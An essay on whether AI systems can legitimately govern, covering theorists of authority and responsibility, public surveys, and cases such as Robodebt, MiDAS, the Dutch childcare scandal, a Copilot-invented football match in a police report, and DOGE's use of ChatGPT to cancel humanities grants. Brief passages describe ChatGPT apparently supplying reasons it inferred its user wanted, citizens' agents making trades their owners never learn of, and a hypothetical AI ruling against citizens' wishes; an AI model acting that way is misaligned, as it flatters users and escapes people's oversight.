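Voters, or a parliament on their behalf, could give an AI system authority and keep the power to withdraw it. This is the best answer to Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?". In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that he never meant the question to be rhetorical and that it can have a satisfactory answer. A law that lets software decide child benefit claims is a modest example, because the agency can point to the statute if someone asks what authorised the computer's decision.

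Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which is worth little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Voters would need to know what the system does and to hear if that changed. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a test of whether an update in effect amends the rule the system applies. If it does, the agency would have to go through a new legal process.

Withdrawing authority from an AI system also requires an alternative to it. An agency that let its caseworkers go ten years ago can't easily switch the system off, even if voters want it to. And voters can't withdraw authority from a system they have never heard of, so officials who quietly follow a chatbot can't use this defence.

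A vote does not automatically answer the other objections. People can authorise a system they can't understand, and a law stating only that "the system shall allocate housing funds" leaves the choice between families and pensioners as hidden as before.

### Is a model easier to inspect than a minister?

Ministers can conceal their real reasons or be mistaken about them. But auditors who can rerun a stored model could swap the families and the pensioners and vary the numbers to estimate how the model values each group. Caputo suggests that AI could also help outsiders examine official decisions by translating technical records and identifying the assumptions behind them. He speculates that future methods might verify a system's reasoning in ways that are impossible with human administrators.

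If this works, it largely answers the objections about incomprehensible procedures, missing explanations and hidden values. But it depends on the agency or its supplier granting access, which companies often refuse to do. Most citizens would also have to rely on auditors, or on another AI system, to tell them what the tests found. That may be acceptable if rival auditors can run the same tests, since citizens could then compare their conclusions.

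Being able to inspect an AI system's reasons does not answer Estlund's objection, because a ruler whose reasons are clear may still have no right to rule. Caputo similarly distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. Voters can blame a minister for a decision even if the minister conceals every reason for it.

### A software agent for every citizen

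The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed replacing politicians with software agents, one for each citizen. According to Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, citizens would train their agents by answering surveys and sharing data, and the agents would then negotiate with one another to design and approve laws. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which citizens decide how much freedom their agents have and when to step in.

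The design is meant to address the objection about authority by letting no expert or central machine rule. It would also convey far more information about people's views than an election does. Someone who likes a party's tax policy but dislikes its housing policy has one vote for both, whereas an agent could act on each view separately.

Its main drawback is the loss of deliberation. Lechterman notes that many theorists think people develop and test their preferences by exchanging reasons in public, whereas an agent works from what its owner already thinks. *Rewiring Democracy* suggests that an agent could check its guesses with its owner, but warns that people who only hear the result may lose the habit of taking part in democracy, or start to believe the agent's version of their views.

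The agents could still compromise, perhaps more efficiently than politicians do. But if an agent drops its owner's opposition to a new water fee in return for more school funding, the owner may not learn about the trade until it is law. No politician made the trade, so none has to defend it at the next election. The owner can retrain their own agent, but it is one of millions, and retraining it removes nobody from power.

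Power would not disappear either. Lechterman, in an article reprinted in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), writes that the experts who design the algorithms would be the real "kingmakers". The only legitimate way to authorise them would probably be to vote, which would bring back representatives. If most agents ran on the same few models, the errors those models share could also persist however much the agents negotiated. Getting started would be another obstacle, according to Lavi, because the scheme needs leaders willing to build a system that takes away their own power.

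### Electing an AI politician

There have been a few AI candidates. Electing one would preserve more of the present system, because voters would choose it and could vote it out. It would also never get tired. Lechterman objects that politicians do much more than answer questions and cast votes. They bargain with colleagues, manage staff and meet people with competing interests. He was writing about simple chatbots, and he accepts that an advanced agent might one day do all this better than most people.

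Better technology would not solve the problem of responsibility. Voters could remove the system from office, but losing would mean nothing to it, and its developer could enter a slightly altered version at the next election. Voters would need to hold the developer responsible, but the developer's name might not be on the ballot.

Lechterman also imagines a much more powerful system, which reads everything humanity has written and rules by its own judgement of justice, whatever citizens prefer. If democracy is valuable only for its results, he argues, people would be morally obliged to hand over power once such a system reliably produced better ones. Others value democracy because it treats people as equals, with nobody born to rule. Lechterman thinks even this defence might fail, because a machine outside society would have no social rank. That seems to overlook the people who would have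 to build, maintain and correct the machine, who would be members of society with far more power than the rest.

The remaining defence is self-determination. People ruled by a wise machine would live under laws they had no part in making, and might reasonably feel that their society was no longer their own. Lechterman leaves open how much this matters, but suspects that many people would accept the loss in exchange for much less injustice.

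### Would the public accept it?

Spain's IE University surveyed people on this before chatbots became popular. In its 2019 survey, a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). In 2021 its researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that 51 percent of Europeans were in favour. Lechterman puts support at over 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain. Because the question combined two proposals, some of this support may have been for having fewer politicians rather than for giving their seats to an AI.

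Later surveys separate the issues somewhat better. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) compared Britain with Japan. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* covers a poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about trust. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans.

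| Survey | Sample and date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering and colleagues | 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, November 2024 | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", from 1 (no support) to 5 | Average 1.40 in the UK, 2.21 in Japan |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39, 31 October to 2 November 2025 | Taking power from most lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most policy decisions | 41% support, 49% oppose |
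| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Trust in AI to "make ethical decisions" | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries, ninth round of its Global Dialogues | Letting AI decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate | 65.8% say never |

People are more willing to let AI help politicians than replace them. When Pickering and colleagues asked about AI "supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", the averages rose to 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan, both still below the middle of the scale. British graduates were more supportive than other people of AI that helps politicians, and less supportive of AI that replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a 2020 German experiment, where people consistently saw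 fully automated decisions as illegitimate. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reached the same conclusion from an August 2026 survey.

The Rasmussen result, which looks like an exception, covers only voters under 40, and its question may partly measure anger at lawmakers. The sponsor's spokesman explained the result by saying that many young people see existing institutions as broken and corrupt. A researcher behind IE University's 2021 poll had also linked its result to a long decline in belief in democracy.

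The clearest evidence that people can trust AI to decide well without wanting it to decide comes from the Collective Intelligence Project. In the ninth round, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38 percent for an earlier round. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding for them, while 49.7 percent chose to decide with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 8.4 percent wanted another person to decide for them, so a large part of the resistance is to having anyone else decide, whether human or AI.

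These figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The participants were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project says they are not a nationally representative sample. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI* (2025), also gives 58 percent for an almost identical statement about local representatives, without explaining the difference.

Even if surveys reliably showed majority support for an AI government, that would not make it legitimate. Surveys measure how people feel about politicians and about a system they have to imagine. Respondents who say yes have not authorised anything, because they have no particular system to judge and cannot withdraw their support if the system governs badly.

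## Who answers when an AI-guided decision goes wrong?

When an AI-guided decision goes wrong, there is usually an official who chose the system, set its rules or failed to check its output, but holding that official accountable is harder. In five of the best-documented cases, courts, auditors, journalists or members of parliament had to establish what had happened. Taxpayers paid almost all of the compensation.

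Three of the five cases involved older software and two involved chatbots. Most explanations of how responsibility gets lost also predate chatbots, and the cases support some of them better than others.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Suppose a tenant wrongly loses housing benefit because the software counted a lodger as a member of the household. A lawyer drafted the regulation, a manager bought the software, a programmer wrote the definition of "household" and a caseworker approved the refusal. Each of them can truthfully say that they did not cause the mistake alone.

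Thompson thought officials should answer personally for their own contributions unless they had a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which often produces a ritual in which a minister "takes responsibility" and nothing else happens, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation because that excuses every individual.

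Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost like this. They point out that bureaucracies deliberately limit individual blame. Civil servants give up much of their freedom to act on their own views, and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This is acceptable in a democracy because the responsibility passes up to people who answer to elected politicians. Responsibility can't pass to software, because discipline works on officials by threatening their income, rank or freedom, and a program doesn't care about any of these.

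### Outputs that nobody could foresee

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that would remain even if only one person were involved. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine would be pointless.

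This differs from an accountability gap because Matthias was asking only whether anyone deserves blame. An agency can compensate a tenant for an error that was nobody's fault, and an official who deserves blame can escape it if nobody finds out what happened.

### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the reputation of the technology and its owners. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot had switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots responded badly. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, although years of automated flying had left them little practice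 at handling such a situation by hand.

A caseworker may have to approve a hundred refusals a day that software has already prepared. If one turns out to be wrong, the agency can say that a human made the decision. That is formally true, but the caseworker had no say in the software, the workload or the time allowed for each file.

### Secret systems and private chats

Sometimes nobody can explain a decision because a company won't reveal how its product works. Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to evaluate teachers, and a low score could contribute to a dismissal. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

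Public bodies often have little power to demand more from suppliers. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. One said councils were "at the mercy of vendors", which did not always act on their feedback in time. Microsoft alone has held public contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier. If a council struggles to get a missing feature added, it will probably also struggle to get an explanation it can give a tenant.

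When the AI is a chatbot, the official may be the one concealing its use. Several people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that council staff used ChatGPT "secretly" or "unsafely" and pasted in confidential case notes. If the conversation is in a personal account, the council has no copy, and an appeals officer who reads the file has no reason to ask for one.

These problems are avoidable. A chatbot conversation is already in writing, so it is easier to preserve than a telephone call. But Schmitz and Bryson warn that believing AI can't be held to account may be self-fulfilling, because an agency that expects no explanation may buy a system that keeps no useful records.

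### The case against responsibility gaps

Some philosophers doubt that AI creates a special responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that we hold people responsible in several ways, including asking for their reasons, demanding amends and expecting them to do better, and that much of this can still apply when they did not control every detail. Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps arise and why they would be so bad.

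On this view, whoever uses an unpredictable system is responsible for the results. A council that sends out a van with faulty brakes can't predict where the van will crash, but it knows enough not to send it. Likewise, an official may not know which false statements a chatbot will make, but everyone who uses one should know by now that it sometimes makes them.

This answers Matthias well in most cases, but practical problems remain. People can't blame someone for using a chatbot unless they know one was used. Several people may also have contributed to the decision to use a system, such as a minister who demanded savings, a manager who signed the contract and an official who typed the question. Finding someone responsible also does not by itself compensate the people who were harmed.

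There is also no obvious culprit if everyone was careful. Suppose an agency tests a system thoroughly, finds that it makes far fewer errors than its staff, and monitors it properly. A tenant still loses a flat because of an error that no reasonable check would have caught. Königs's second question helps here, because the lack of a culprit need not matter much if the tenant gets help anyway. Several countries compensate people for rare vaccine injuries without having to blame anyone, and a benefits agency could do the same.

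### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings for longer periods, often a full year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

This works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the $13,000 over the whole year, so the person appears to have earned $500 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, then:

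alleged debt = 13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600

Robodebt could claim a debt from someone who owed nothing. Under the older process, staff usually contacted the employer before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the calculation themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't respond, the debt calculated from their averaged income stood.

The scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2014, before it began, lawyers in the responsible department advised that averaging did not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found that individual debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, which avoided a binding court ruling, and kept sending debt notices. It did not concede until November 2019, in a test case brought by a former student,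 Deanna Amato.

The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation under a class action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It also found that Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when officials designed the scheme and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

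A separate inquiry examined each official's own conduct, roughly as Thompson recommended. In 2024 it found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct. Renée Leon, who ran the department in the scheme's last years, had broken it 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. But Leon and her predecessor, Kathryn Campbell, had both left the public service, so neither faced a penalty under the code.

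### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. It compared claimants' reports with those from employers. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing reply as proof of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged income, spreading an employer's quarterly figure evenly across the weeks of the quarter.

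The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment and interest, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe more than $5,000. Some people learned about the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

When the agency later reviewed its decisions, it found that about 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made with no staff involved were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 percent of those were wrong. Together that is roughly 44,000 false accusations in about two years.

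Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern, and a union joined some of them in a federal lawsuit in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings that year, and a critical state audit followed in 2016. Michigan refunded about $21 million and replaced the agency's director. But the state argued for years that its victims could not sue it for damages. Michigan's highest court rejected this argument in 2022, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. That would be about $450 for each of the 44,000 findings, before legal fees, and some of the people accused had gone bankrupt.

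### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of errors, and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The model learned from past cases, and its factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The staff who received an application could not see why it had scored highly.

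The worst harm came from how the authority applied the law, not from the score itself. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not document a €100 payment could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this "all or nothing" approach until October 2019.

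Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, began challenging the authority years before the scandal became national news. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, uncovered the rest of it. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

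The resignation was less severe than it sounds, because an election was due two months later, Rutte stayed on as caretaker, and his party won. He remained prime minister until 2024. The inquiry found fault with ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, which was probably fair, but it meant that none of them took much of the blame.

### People chose the rules

None of these scandals depended on a chatbot, and two hardly needed a computer because their calculations were as simple as dividing by 26. Officials in Australia and Michigan chose rules that would predictably lead them to accuse innocent people, and software let them apply those rules to far more people than their staff could have reached.

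Matthias's argument therefore explains very little about Robodebt or MiDAS. The Dutch model is closer to what he had in mind because it learned from data, but people decided to include nationality as a factor and to reclaim whole benefits over small gaps in paperwork. The problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread among many people, better explains the delays. Australian lawyers saw the legal problem, tribunal members saw the wrong debts and recipients saw the wrong sums, while the people who could have stopped Robodebt avoided or withheld the information.

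### The football match that never took place

Chatbots could make these problems worse, because an official can rely on one without a contract or a budget, and without colleagues knowing. One such case in Britain led to a parliamentary investigation.

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which the police advise on public events, recommended giving Maccabi fans no tickets. West Midlands Police had favoured this option, mainly because it feared disorder and protests. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report to use in "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October.

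The report stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary views of the chief inspector of constabulary, based on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. One interviewee said that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

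Craig Guildford, the head of the force, had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that nobody used AI to prepare the report. He had attributed the mistake to "one individual doing one Google search", according to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*. On 12 January 2026, 80 days after the report, he wrote to the committee that the error "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot".

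Press coverage often presented the invented match as a cause of the ban. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* says the force used the claim to help justify the ban, and OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) says the false information led to it. The dates do not support the second claim. The group gave its advice on 16 October, and the recordings Cooke reviewed show that the police did not mention the match in their briefing that day. The match appeared eight days later, so at most it helped to keep the ban in place. Cooke does suggest that errors in the police's written material were already in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, but his letter does not give a date for the Copilot search.

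The report also had many errors that did not come from Copilot. It stated that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. It also stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas the Dutch police knew of one Maccabi fan whom others had thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had affected the force's assessment. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

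This case did not leave a responsibility gap, because anyone could have caught the error by checking a list of West Ham's results, even though nobody could have predicted that Copilot would invent this particular match. The force's intelligence unit had not checked all the material, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The force also kept poor records. An officer who took notes at a meeting with the Dutch police typed them up as an email and threw the originals away.

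Guildford first blamed the error on one unnamed person using a search engine, much as Elish would expect, but the consequences eventually reached Guildford himself. The force apologised and suspended the use of Copilot, the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired in January 2026. He had given parliament a confident answer about a tool whose use he either did not know about or did not disclose. If he did not know, the case shows how informal reliance on AI can prevent even a chief from giving a true account of his organisation's work.

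### Invented citations

Other official documents have cited sources that do not exist. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments. In Australia in 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, found that it cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and it refunded the final instalment of its fee.

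Accountability worked fairly well in this case because anyone can check whether a paper exists, and because a contract named a company that could be made to pay. It is harder to tell whether the invented sources influenced the conclusions. The Australian government said that correcting the references did not change the report's recommendations. That could mean that the recommendations had other support, or that the references had never been the reason for them.

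### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The most complete public account of officials deferring to a chatbot comes from a lawsuit in New York. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 research and cultural grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge who decided the case, describes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* how the government chose which grants to cancel.

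President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had rated each grant for its connection to the subject. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then took over. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of awarding grants or judging work in the humanities. Neither read the grant applications. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had not linked to DEI. He pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", requesting a yes or no and a reason in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it.

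Almost anything can "relate at all" to a vague idea. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and an edition of ancient Roman laws, on the grounds that the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. Models do have this tendency, but nobody tested for it here, and the wording of the question alone may explain the answers.

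By law, NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had the authority to decide on its grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced many of the reasons in the spreadsheet. He saw that some made no sense and wrote to Fox that those grants should continue, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters and ended them with McDonald's typed name, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". They sent the letters from an address outside the agency.

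### How the ChatGPT list came to light

At first the court did not know that AI was involved. The government submitted 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT or showed how the grants were selected. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete, and the government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. It tried to withhold another 96 as legally privileged, but she ordered it to produce those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

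The new documents changed the outcome. In July 2025 McMahon had found that the grantees had not yet shown they were likely to win their argument that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In May 2026, with the spreadsheets, emails and testimony before her, she ruled that DOGE had lacked that authority and that the cancellations had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection.

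The government had argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, holding that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had called its answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. The ruling gives legal force to the position of Tigard and Königs. Fox chose the tool, wrote the question and used the answers, so not understanding the tool was no excuse.

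ChatGPT probably had less influence on how many grants were canceled than the publicity suggests. Fox had searched the grants for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" and listed the "Craziest Grants" before the first meeting with the agency's leaders. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that lost their funding because of a DEI label, but others lost it without one, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. If officials intend to cancel nearly everything, a chatbot mostly supplies the reasons. But nobody has identified any other reason for canceling a project such as the one on Roman laws, and a person who read the application would have struggled to come up with the reason ChatGPT gave.

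The grantees won an order voiding the cancellations, but it awards no damages and does not require the government to pay out the grants immediately. The government appealed in July 2026. Some losses cannot be undone whatever the outcome. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, lost an entire fellowship that depended on $30,000 of NEH money. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official roles, so they personally pay nothing under the judgment.

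### The five cases compared

| Case | Rule or model | Scale | How the error surfaced | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Annual income divided by 26 | About 433,000 people | Test case, then a royal commission | Refunds and A$587 million in compensation; 12 officials found in breach of their code |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Mismatched records or no reply treated as fraud | About 44,000 false findings | Lawsuits and a state audit | Refunds and a $20 million settlement; agency director replaced |
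| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Risk score, then "all or nothing" repayment | More than 40,000 parents | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | At least €30,000 per victim; government resigned |
| West Midlands Police | Copilot search result, unchecked | One false match in a report supporting a ban on away fans | Journalists, a parliamentary committee and inspectors | Apology; Copilot suspended; chief constable retired |
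| Humanities grants, US | ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers, alongside staff ratings | More than 1,400 grants | Documents disclosed by court order | Cancellations void; no damages; government appealed |

The responsibility gap is the theory that fits these cases worst. Someone could have caught every error with a calculator, a list of football results or a few minutes' reading. The errors may have been this easy to catch because the systems were so bad. Officials would have a much better excuse for trusting a system that is nearly always right and whose rare mistakes look plausible, so Matthias's problem could become more serious as AI improves.

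Elish's crumple zone fits the five cases in an unexpected way, since in none of them did a junior employee take most of the public blame. McDonald, who put his name to a decision he didn't control, was the head of an agency, and the court explained in a 143-page ruling who had really made it. A caseworker who signs off on a system's decision in the same way is unlikely to get such a ruling.

Size also helped expose these failures. Robodebt and MiDAS made the same mistake thousands of times, so lawyers could spot a pattern and victims could sue together. The police report concerned a match that was already in the news. If a caseworker privately asks a chatbot about one tenant and copies its answer, there may be no pattern to find. The tenant might appeal and even win without learning that a chatbot was involved. The caseworker would still be responsible, as Tigard and Königs would say, but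 nobody would know to ask them about the chatbot.

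## Does a human reviewer catch the AI's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they miss others and overturn some correct results, so review can increase the total number of errors. On average across experiments, people working with an AI system do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Review works best when the reviewer is good at the task, has information the system lacks, and has the time and authority to act on it.

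### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 housing benefit applications and gets 5 percent of them wrong. A caseworker reviews every result, catches 30 percent of the errors and wrongly reverses 2 percent of the correct results. The caseworker corrects 15 of the system's 50 errors, leaving 35, but creates 19 new ones by reversing 2 percent of the 950 correct results. The total after review is 54 errors, four more than without review.

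This caseworker is not careless, and is 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. Errors still rise, because there are 19 times as many right results to spoil. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

e · c > (1 − e) · f

Here e is the share of results the AI system gets wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct results the reviewer reverses. The left side is the number of errors the reviewer removes per case, and the right side is the number the reviewer adds. This caseworker removes as many errors as they add when the system errs in 6.25 percent of cases.

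| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its results. If the system gets 1 percent of decisions wrong, a caseworker who catches every mistake but wrongly reverses about 2 percent of correct results would remove 10 errors per 1,000 decisions and add about 20. A caseworker who catches 30 percent of the errors would have to wrongly reverse no more than about 3 in 1,000 correct results to avoid adding more errors than they remove.

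The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but some do more harm than others. A tenant who wrongly loses housing benefit may lose their flat, while a small overpayment costs the agency a little money. In the 5 percent example, review is still worthwhile if the average error it corrects does at least 1.3 times as much harm as the average error it adds. In the 1 percent example, the corrected errors would have to do about 6.6 times as much harm on average.

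Human review has purposes besides accuracy. A tenant may want a person to hear about their unusual circumstances, and an appeals body needs somebody to question. These purposes could justify having a reviewer who adds a few errors, but agencies usually justify review by saying that the reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan is a prominent critic of relying on human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

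Green mainly objects that people can't do the checking these documents assume. They often accept a system's bad advice and reject its good advice. Part of the problem is that an agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks them to spot its bad predictions. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong.

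The usual remedies for automation bias are training and explanations. According to the research Green cites, training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

He also argues that oversight policies shield faulty systems from criticism. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

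Green finds the same problem in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's highest court, which let judges consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing. The court relied on judges' freedom to disregard the score, and upheld the sentence in this case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful to judges only if it is allowed to change their sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

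The claim that human review gives agencies cover holds even if reviewers are fairly good, because an agency can point to them instead of fixing the system. The claim that people can't do the checking is empirical, and the evidence is more mixed than Green's summary suggests. That evidence comes mainly from experiments on how people treat advice, field trials in courts, and reviews that pool many experiments.

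### Whose advice do people follow?

Automation bias also includes failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Psychologists have found the bias in many fields, but not always in experiments on public decisions.

Researchers in the Netherlands showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. The algorithm's advice was no more persuasive than the expert's. This rules out special deference to machines in that setting, but people may still defer too much to advice from any source.

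A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

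In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers would probably reject a bad recommendation that seemed odd to them, but they would be much less likely to catch one that repeated their own mistake. They might also reject a good recommendation that contradicted that mistake.

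*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, which comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of real applicants. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

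Despite the warning, participants followed the generic system as often as others followed the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people could override it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

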